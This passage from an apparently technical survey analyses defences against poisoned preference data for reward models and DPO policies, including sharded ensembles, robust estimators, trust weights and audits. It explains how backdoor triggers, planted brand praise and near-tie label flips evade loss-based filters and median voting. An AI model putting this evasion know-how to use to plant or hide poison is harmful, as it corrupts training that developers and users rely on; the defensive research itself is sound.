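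None of these experiments trained a reward model. Rando and Tramèr disrupted theirs with about 210 poisoned pairs, and Wu and colleagues needed about 90 label flips. But each figure comes from only one dataset size, so we can't tell whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the data.

The simple model used earlier for planted praise shows how training choices affect the answer. There, training adds up the losses on the n poisoned pairs, so the learned boost w depends only on the count. It falls from about 4.7 with 500 pairs to 2.3 with 25. If training instead averages the loss over all N pairs and adds a penalty of cw²/2, the boost satisfies

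(n/N) / (1 + e^w) = c · w

and only the share n/N matters. Real training usually averages the loss, which points to the share. But it also stops after a few passes through the data, and a model trained on a small shard takes fewer steps towards the poison, which points to the count. A developer who runs extra passes to make up for the small shard partly gives up that advantage.

Even where the number of poisoned members matters, the effect may shrink gradually rather than vanish. A reward boost of 2.3 points at β = 0.1 still multiplies the target's odds by several billion.

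How much splitting helps probably also depends on the kind of poison. A secret trigger appears in no honest pair, so the model has to learn it from the poisoned examples alone, and a small shard may not contain enough of them. Flipped labels on a common topic compete with honest labels on that topic. Random splitting keeps the ratio between the two roughly constant, so it should help much less against flipped labels.

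### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, then no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of size N, up to a constant factor. They reason that with N/n poisoned examples in the data, a random sample of n contains one on average, so the learner cannot count on all n being clean.

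They prove this for several simple classification problems and conjecture that it holds generally. The attacker in the conjecture is strong, since it knows the distribution of clean data and can add and remove examples.

If a reward model needs 5,000 pairs to judge a certain kind of response, the conjectured limit for a dataset of 100,000 pairs is roughly 20 poisoned ones. If it needs only 200, the limit is roughly 500. The number needed, n, differs between inputs, so the same dataset may tolerate hundreds of poisoned pairs about politeness but only a few about drug interactions.

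If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is close to the best possible defence, because shards of size n give N/n votes and the ensemble tolerates a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n. Improving the defence then means finding models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues did this for image classifiers with better data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image), which let them use more and smaller shards. The number of poisoned examples that the ensemble provably tolerated doubled on one dataset and more than tripled on another, at about the same accuracy. A better pretrained language model might do the same for reward models, but every shard's model would then depend on it, and splitting the preference data doesn't protect against a flaw in it.

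### Splitting by contributor

Random assignment spreads one dishonest contributor's pairs over every shard. If the developer knows who supplied each pair, it can put each contributor's pairs in a single shard. With 20 equal contributors and one shard for each, all 500 poisoned pairs fall in one shard, where they make up 10% of the data. The member trained on that shard will almost certainly learn the poison, but the other 19 are trained without it, and the median score stays within the range of their scores. The protection no longer depends on how many pairs the attacker poisons, or on whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the data determines if a member learns the poison.

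When the data is split by contributor, the defence depends on how many contributors are dishonest. Someone who opens 500 labelling accounts and poisons one pair from each spreads the poison as widely as random assignment would. Splitting by contributor therefore suits a developer with a few identifiable vendors better than an open platform where accounts are easy to open. With many small contributors, the developer could group several in each shard, perhaps by agency or payment details.

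Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, tested the approach on images. Five contributors supplied the data, and one to three of them were adversaries. Each adversary supplied 10% of the dataset, put a trigger on all its images and gave them the same false label. The defence trained one classifier per contributor, using that contributor's labelled images and the other contributors' images without labels, and combined the five predictions.

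With one adversary, an ordinary classifier's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset fell from 87.3% to 12.3% when the trigger appeared. The contributor-aware ensemble scored 93.4% with or without the trigger. With three adversaries, the ensemble scored about 92.5% when each trigger appeared.

In that last result, each of the three adversaries used its own trigger and target label, so any one trigger misled only one classifier in five. If all three had shared a trigger and a target, they would have controlled three of the five votes, so the result does not show that the defence can survive a dishonest majority. The ensemble also used a different network and a training method that learns from unlabelled images, so its higher accuracy on clean images is not a benefit of splitting.

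Contributors can also disagree honestly. If only one vendor employs doctors, the median score will not reflect any problem that only that vendor's model detects. Systematic differences between vendors widen the range of clean scores, which weakens the guarantee. A developer could instead estimate how far to trust each labeller, but that requires different methods.

### Twenty policies that vote on each word

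*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applied partition aggregation to preference data for language models. Ghitu and Wicker split HH-RLHF into 20 shards and trained one policy on each with DPO. To write a reply, the 20 policies vote on each token (a word or part of a word), and all of them continue from the winning token.

They tested the defence against the *PoisonBench* attack, with about 10% of the data poisoned and a fixed question at the end of the prompt as the trigger. The table gives the increase in mentions of the attacker's chosen subject, in percentage points, for the subject on which each single model was most vulnerable. It also gives the share of replies whose first token was certified to withstand one or nine changes to the data.

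| Model | Subject | Attack on one model | Attack on 20 voters | Certified, 1 change | Certified, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 48.9 | 5.73 | 94.6% | 45.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 13.3 | 1.11 | 86.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 40.5 | 2.90 | 91.8% | 22.5% |

The attack succeeded less often against the voters than against the single model in all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling temperature. The certificates don't explain this, because they don't cover an attack that changed 10% of the dataset, or thousands of pairs. With 20 voters, a certificate can cover at most nine changes, and only if the vote is unanimous, because withstanding nine changes requires a lead of 19 votes.

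The result is also hard to explain by the split alone. A random split leaves about 10% poison in every shard and probably hundreds of poisoned pairs, more than many of the attacks described above needed. Shorter training is a likely factor. To keep the total computation equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps but each voter for 250, of which the first 100 were a warm-up at a reduced learning rate. Each voter may have learned less from its data, including less of the backdoor. The comparison doesn't include a single model trained for 250 steps, which would have tested this explanation.

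Voting on tokens may also suppress the attack in a way that doesn't carry over to rewards. Twenty backdoored policies might all tend to mention Tesla, but at different points in the reply. If each independently has a 30% chance of starting the name at a given word, a majority does so less than 2% of the time. Twenty backdoored reward models, however, would each raise the score of a finished reply that mentions Tesla anywhere, so their median would rise too.

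The results are therefore encouraging for voting policies but only indirect evidence for reward ensembles. Nobody seems to have trained reward models on separate shards of poisoned preference data and then trained a policy on their median.

Ghitu and Wicker also certify a weaker property, validity, which holds if the attacker cannot make a particular harmful continuation win, even if they can change the token in other ways. For OLMo-1B, nine changes provably could not make the first token of the harmful reply win in 54.8% of cases, while full stability was certified in 45.5%. A reward ensemble could similarly check only whether a harmful answer can overtake a refusal, and ignore changes in the order of harmless answers.

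### When splitting lowers the tolerance

The standard certificate assumes that changing a single label gives an attacker control of a shard's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) introduces EnsembleCert, which instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to flip in each shard to change its vote, then finds the fewest flips that would change the overall result.

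With this information, fewer shards often gave better guarantees. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 classifiers provably withstood 219 flipped labels for the median test image, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the figures were 356 flips with 12 classifiers and 82 with 1,200. In several comparisons, one classifier trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than any ensemble trained on shards.

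Suppose an attacker must flip 1,000 labels to change the answer of an undivided model, and that learning depends on the share of labels flipped. If the data is split into 21 shards, each shard requires about 48 flips. The attacker needs to win only 11 shards, so about 524 flips are enough. Splitting therefore roughly halves the number of flips needed by an attacker who can choose where to make them. If learning instead depends on the count of flipped labels, splitting raises the number needed about elevenfold, because each of the 11 shards requires as many flips as the undivided dataset did.

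The share matters for the classifiers in these experiments. Mohgaonkar and colleagues mainly studied extremely wide networks with strong regularisation, which keeps any single label from having much influence. In one version, the prediction is a weighted sum of all the training labels. The certificates cover only flipped labels, not inserted examples with a trigger, and the experiments used images. The results are a good reason to measure how many flips a shard's model can withstand before choosing a large k, though they don't show that splitting would harm a reward model.

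### What splitting costs

Smaller shards produce weaker models. When Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10 into 50 shards, their ensemble classified 70.2% of images correctly, but with 1,000 shards it classified only 44.5% correctly. Accuracy fell much less when all the classifiers shared features learned from the unlabelled images, from 90.9% with 50 shards to 89.0% with 1,000. Reward models resemble this second case because their base model has already learned most of what it needs from unlabelled text.

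A tool-calling experiment by Ghitu and Wicker suggests that a shard can be as small as 100 examples when the base model is capable enough. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each to choose among 150 software tools. The ensemble picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have needed to change at least 249 examples to cause a different valid tool call. However, preference labels are noisier than labels for tool choice, which usually has a clear right answer.

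Combining the scores recovers part of the accuracy that each member loses by training on less data. If the errors of the shard models were independent and shrank in proportion to the amount of data, the mean of the shard models would be about as accurate as one model trained on everything. The median's error would have about 1.5 times the variance of the mean's. These assumptions are optimistic because models that share a base also share some errors.

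Some methods give each member more data by letting shards overlap. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses every example in several training sets, in a fixed pattern that still limits how many classifiers one example can affect. This improves the certificates for voting classifiers. Under a median of rewards, a poisoned pair that reaches three members counts as three of the corruptions that the median can tolerate.

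Splitting the data need not increase the total compute for training, since each pair still goes through one model per pass. Scoring takes more compute and memory. At two bytes per parameter, 21 reward models with 7 billion parameters each take up about 294 gigabytes, compared with 14 for one. Low-rank adapters on a shared base model would greatly reduce this. A reward ensemble runs only during policy training, so users receive an ordinary single model, whereas policies that vote must all run for every reply. When Ghitu and Wicker ran their 500 tool-calling models one after another on a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3.

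A high certificate can also coincide with a loss of quality. In the preference experiments, the later parts of replies were often easier to certify than the earlier ones because many of the voters were giving the same stock refusal. Ghitu and Wicker attribute this partly to the lack of data in each shard. Reward models trained on too little data could similarly agree because they all reward crude features such as length or politeness, which would narrow the range of clean scores without making them more accurate.

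Splitting the data probably harms learning about rare topics most. If a dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 40 honest ones about a dangerous drug interaction, 20 random shards get two each on average, and about one shard in eight gets none. Suppose a model needs five such pairs to learn about the interaction. Only about one shard in twenty has that many, so the median reward would not reflect the warning. A backdoor with 40 examples would fail for the same reason, and taking the median does not distinguish between the two. A developer could help more members learn about important rare topics by collecting more pairs on them from trusted labellers and adding some to every shard, but any poison among those additions would again reach every member.

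## Estimation methods built for corrupted feedback

Splitting the data limits how many ensemble members a poisoned pair can reach, but training still treats every pair a member receives as honest. Several methods instead assume that some comparisons are false and change how a reward model learns from the data, so they can help a single reward model as well as each member of an ensemble. These methods mostly rely on honest comparisons that contradict the false ones, and an attacker can choose a subject on which no such comparisons exist.

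### Trimming the worst-explained comparisons

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker sees all N comparisons and changes up to εN of them, altering labels, responses or both. Their estimator, trimmed maximum likelihood, fits the reward to the comparisons that it can explain best:

maximise Σ log P_θ(label i) over the reward parameters θ and the set S of comparisons i, where S contains (1 − ε)N of them

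Finding the exact maximum is hard, so the algorithm alternates between fitting a reward and keeping the (1 − ε)N comparisons most likely under that reward. It stops when the likelihood barely improves. The developer has to supply ε.

The error in θ is guaranteed to grow roughly in proportion to ε, provided that the reward is a linear function of known features and the honest comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the average squared difference between the two responses' features must be at least 5ε in each direction. For example, if ε is 0.5% and one feature records whether a response praises a brand, then one response but not the other must praise the brand in at least 2.5% of honest pairs. The condition also limits the number of features, because the squared differences over all directions add up to at most 4. At ε = 0.5%, there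 can be at most 160 features, while the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model typically outputs about 4,000.

A second version of the method allows for gaps in the data. It collects every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the trimmed estimate does, then trains the policy against whichever of them gives it the smallest advantage over a reference policy. For single replies described by d features, the allowed loss in average log-likelihood is 6ε√d, plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. Unlike the earlier uncertainty penalties, this protects against planted praise. Ignoring the praise lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.66 on each poisoned pair, or 0.66ε on average across the dataset. That is below the allowed loss, so a reward function that ignores the praise always stays in the collection. Praising the brand therefore doesn't improve the policy's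 worst-case result, however consistent the poisoned pairs are.

With many features, however, the allowance becomes too large. At ε = 0.5% and d = 4,096, it is 1.92, but a reward function that scores every response equally loses at most 0.69. The collection then includes that function, so there is no reason to move the policy away from the reference. The guarantee is also weaker, because the bound on the policy's shortfall grows with ε^(1/4). Reducing the corruption sixteenfold only halves the bound, though a further variant with a different coverage condition improves the rate to √ε. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in a grid world and left language models to future work.

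### An error term for each comparison

R³M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keeps every comparison but gives each one its own error term δ:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + δ)

Training adds a cost of λ|δ| for each comparison, so that δ stays at zero unless the label is hard to explain. For a given reward model, the best value is

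δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), 0}

With λ = 0.1, R³M leaves a comparison uncorrected if the labelled winner already leads by 2.2 points or more. Otherwise δ adds the shortfall, which limits how much the comparison can change the scores. For a pair whose labelled winner trails by 3 points, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.95 under ordinary training and 0.1 under R³M.

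The cap does little against poisoned pairs that no other data contradicts. In the simple model used earlier, the reward model learned a 3.35-point boost for praise from 99 poisoned pairs. At that boost, each pair pushes with a strength of only 0.03, well below the cap, so R³M learns the same 3.35 points. Setting λ to 0.01 reduces the boost to 0.99, but it would also limit the weight learned from 99 honest pairs about another feature to 0.99.

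R³M's guarantee holds when only s of the n comparisons have errors, those errors are bounded, and there are finitely many prompts and responses. The average squared error in the score gap over the training pairs is then at most a constant times (s + d) / n, where d is the number of prompt-response combinations. The estimate is therefore about as accurate as one from clean data if s is no larger than d.

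An attack can succeed even when the average error over training pairs is small. The constant that multiplies s/n in the theorem is at least 256, so if 0.1% of the pairs are corrupt, the bound allows an average squared error of 0.26 from corruption alone. Turning a 3-point lead into a 3-point deficit on those pairs would add only 0.036 to that average.

### Why well-learned poison has a low loss

Both estimators identify false comparisons by how poorly the model fits them, as does the simpler method of deleting the pairs with the highest training loss. The table shows that loss, −log P(label), for four kinds of pair, assuming that honest labellers agree with each other 75% of the time on ordinary pairs and 95% on clear ones.

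| Comparison | Labelled winner's lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair, majority label | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary pair, honest minority label | −1.1 | 1.39 |
| Clear pair, label flipped by an attacker | −2.9 | 3.00 |
| Planted praise, after 99 poisoned pairs | 3.35 | 0.03 |

A filter would find the flipped labels on clear pairs, because many honest comparisons contradict them. But it would keep all the planted praise and delete honest minority labels. Even if a developer scored the planted pairs with a clean reward model whose scores did not depend on praise, their loss would be 0.69, below that of the minority labels.

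*RLHFPoison* tested such a filter against its own attack, which flips 5% of the labels to favour longer answers. Removing the 5% of training examples with the highest loss shortened the policy's answers from 86 tokens to 77 on average, compared with 63 for the clean policy. But the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, compared with 7.4% for the clean policy. The reward model hardly changed. It scored the longer answer higher in 50.2% of test pairs before filtering and 49.5% after.

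The choice of poisoned pairs probably explains much of this. The flipped pairs are near-ties, so their loss is about 0.69 whichever answer is labelled as better. The clean reward model misranks about 30% of test pairs, all of which have a loss above 0.69. If the training data is similar, a filter that deletes only 5% of pairs will mostly delete unpoisoned ones. Some of those may have been difficult examples that the policy needed for safety, though the experiment doesn't establish why harmfulness rose.

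Bukharin and colleagues also found that filtering can help or hurt. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two public datasets, removed the pairs that the trained model fit poorly, and trained again. Filtering raised the win rate against the starting model from 57.7% to 62.6% on Reddit summaries but lowered it from 59.9% to 55.1% on dialogue. The DPO version of R³M improved both, to 62.1% on summaries and 64.1% on dialogue. It gave a nonzero error term to 10.8% of the summary comparisons and 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons. Claude 3, which was also the judge for the win rates, agreed with the labels less often on those comparisons than on the rest. Both datasets kept their original labels, so these results are evidence about ordinary labeling mistakes, not deliberate poisoning.

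The timing of a filter may matter for some backdoors. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, thousands of honest pairs without the secret word contradict the poisoned ones. A reward model that has learned the general preference but not yet the exception would give the poisoned pairs a high loss. Checking the loss early in training, or with a separate model trained on trusted data, could reveal them. Planted praise contradicts no general preference, so neither check would help.

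### Random and targeted flips in 2026 tests

Results under random flips are a poor guide to how these methods handle targeted ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares the two kinds of flip in simulations with a linear reward. Its method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight between 1 (trusted) and 0 (reversed), and lowers the weight only if the fitted model contradicts the label. The table gives the angle, in radians, between the learned and true reward directions. The feature-linked flips depend on a feature unrelated to the true preference, and the clear-cut flips affect only pairs whose true rewards differ by at least 3.5 points.

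| Method | Random flips, 10–40% | Feature-linked flips, 10–40% | Clear-cut flips, 5–10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.383 | 0.591 | 0.150 |
| Trimmed likelihood | 0.383 | 0.576 | 0.095 |
| Error term per comparison, as in R³M | 0.377 | 0.580 | 0.121 |
| RW-DPO | 0.378 | 0.566 | 0.092 |
| Training on correct labels | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.078 |

When the flips are clear-cut, the robust methods undo much of the damage. Trimming found 94% of the flips, and 95% of the comparisons it removed were flipped. The error-term method found 99% but also flagged 35% of the clean comparisons. Feature-linked flips are closest to an attack on a chosen subject. For these, the best method reduced the angle by only 0.025, while correct labels would have reduced it by 0.438. Under random flips, the robust methods reduced the overall error in the reward weights from 0.63 to about 0.4, but the angle hardly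 changed, so they mostly corrected the size of the weights.

Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can recover the true direction even if a fixed share of labels is false, whereas R³M's guarantee requires that share to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. But their proof assumes an initial fit close to the right direction, and they note that a minority of feature-linked flips can prevent such a fit. They also show that even someone who knows the true reward cannot always tell whether a single label was flipped. If honest and flipped labels are equally likely and the true gap between the responses is d points, the error rate is at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a one-point gap and 5% for three points.

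Their language-model experiment used only random flips. With 10% of the labels flipped, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO won 45.9% of comparisons against one trained on the original labels, and with 30% flipped it won 34.5%. RW-DPO won 53.4% and 55.1% at the same two flip rates. Its weights flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and at most half of the flagged pairs had been flipped. Catching 30% can be enough when random errors partly cancel, but an attack on one subject might survive among the 70% missed.

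In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) tested targeted flips on a language model with 1 billion parameters. Their attacker flips the pairs with the largest score gaps. With random flips, the most accurate method was rDPO, which corrects the training loss for a known flip rate. With targeted flips, Dr. DPO did well at low poisoning rates, and TPO beat all the others at higher ones. Every method lost accuracy as the poisoning rate rose.

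TPO penalizes large leads, so the training target is a lead of log((1 − ρ)/ρ) instead of an unlimited one. With ρ = 0.05, that is about 2.9 points. The limit applies equally to honest and poisoned pairs. The test measured average accuracy on clean preferences, so it doesn't show whether TPO would have stopped an attack that promotes a brand or plants a trigger.

Flipping the pairs with the largest gaps does the most damage per label to overall accuracy, but it also contradicts the honest data most obviously. Bukharin and colleagues used this kind of attack on three simulated robots. With about 6% of the pairs flipped, R³M's policies earned 90%, 92% and 29% of the return obtained with the true reward, compared with 94%, 88% and 19% for ordinary training. With 25% flipped, R³M's policies earned between 16% and 26%, and ordinary training between 8% and 21%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden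 would more likely flip near-ties, as in *RLHFPoison*, or pairs on a subject that honest labellers rarely see.

### Trust weights for each source

If the developer knows who supplied each comparison, a source's whole record can count as evidence. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust weight α for each expert together with one shared reward:

P(expert prefers y₁ | x) = σ(α · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

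An expert whose labels usually agree with the learned reward gets a positive weight, and one who labels at random gets a weight near zero. An expert who consistently gives the wrong label gets a negative weight, which flips those labels and makes them useful. The experts don't have to label the same pairs.

Changing the sign of the reward and every trust weight leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Suppose three vendors are honest and two reverse every label. The data fit the true reward with weights of 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, and fit the opposite reward equally well with −1, −1, −1, 1 and 1. Training starts with a reward of zero and equal trust, so the larger group determines the direction of the learned reward. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. In synthetic tests that met this condition, the method found the right direction about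 99% of the time. It also produced better policies than three existing methods on four simulated control tasks.

A single trust weight per source doesn't protect against a vendor that lies about only one subject. Suppose honest labels agree with the better response 75% of the time and a vendor reverses 1% of its labels, all of them about one medicine. Its overall agreement falls to 74.5%, but its trust weight is still about 98% of an honest vendor's, so the false labels keep almost their full influence. A vendor could also exploit the negative weights by reversing its labels on every subject except the medicine. The method would then invert its honest labels about the medicine, though honest vendors' labels on that subject could outweigh the inverted ones.

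### When dishonest sources are the majority

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study evaluators that are honest in most contexts and biased in a few. Suppose three of five AI judges prefer answer A on some subject and two prefer answer B. Either A is better and the two are lying, or B is better and the three are lying. The feedback is the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the feedback can choose correctly in both. A developer who knows that most judges are honest on this subject can rule out the second case, but the judges' honesty on other subjects does not show that most are honest on this one. This limit applies to the mean, the median, learned trust weights, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' median across labellers.

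The published proof covers less than this argument. The two situations it constructs are supposed to produce identical feedback, but their formulas match only if a context has no honest evaluators. Swapping the honest and dishonest judges' roles, as in the example, supports the broader claim.

A secret trigger is a context of this kind. Only poisoned examples contain it, so all the feedback about it is dishonest even if 99.5% of the dataset is honest. Once the model has learned the triggered pairs, it fits them well, so trimming keeps them and R³M leaves them uncorrected. The contributor's trust weight depends almost entirely on their other examples. Honest preferences on similar prompts without the trigger may suggest that something is wrong, but only if the developer assumes that the unfamiliar word should make no difference.

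Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that the learner needs outside information, and propose audits that reveal the truth for a small random share of cases. Their algorithm uses these audits to learn the contexts in which each evaluator is reliable, and weights their feedback accordingly. In their experiments, it recovered the true objective when 80% of evaluators were adversarial, while a median-based rule did worse than a naive baseline. The theory assumes that an audit indicates an evaluator's reliability more accurately than chance.

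Random audits seldom include rare contexts. If a developer audits 1% of comparisons and a trigger appears in 0.1% of them, the developer will audit, on average, one comparison containing the trigger for every 100,000 in the dataset. In a dataset of that size, the developer has a 37% chance of auditing none.

With 500 triggered pairs instead of 100, the same audit would find about five. If auditors also disagree with a quarter of ordinary labels, there would be roughly 250 other disagreements, so counting disagreements would not reveal the attack. Searching for words that occur mainly in disputed pairs might reveal it, and the developer could then check every pair containing the suspicious word. Auditing by contributor or subject would also give small groups more attention than a random sample does.

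Near-ties are harder to audit because neither answer is clearly better, even to an honest auditor. Suppose an attacker flips 5% of the labels, always towards the longer answer, on pairs where auditors would choose the longer answer half the time. In an audit of 1,000 pairs, the original labels would favour the longer answer about 25 more times than the auditors do, but ordinary disagreement would typically shift that difference by about 15 in either direction. With 5,000 pairs, the excess would be about 125 and the typical shift about 35, so the developer could notice the attack if they think to compare answer lengths.
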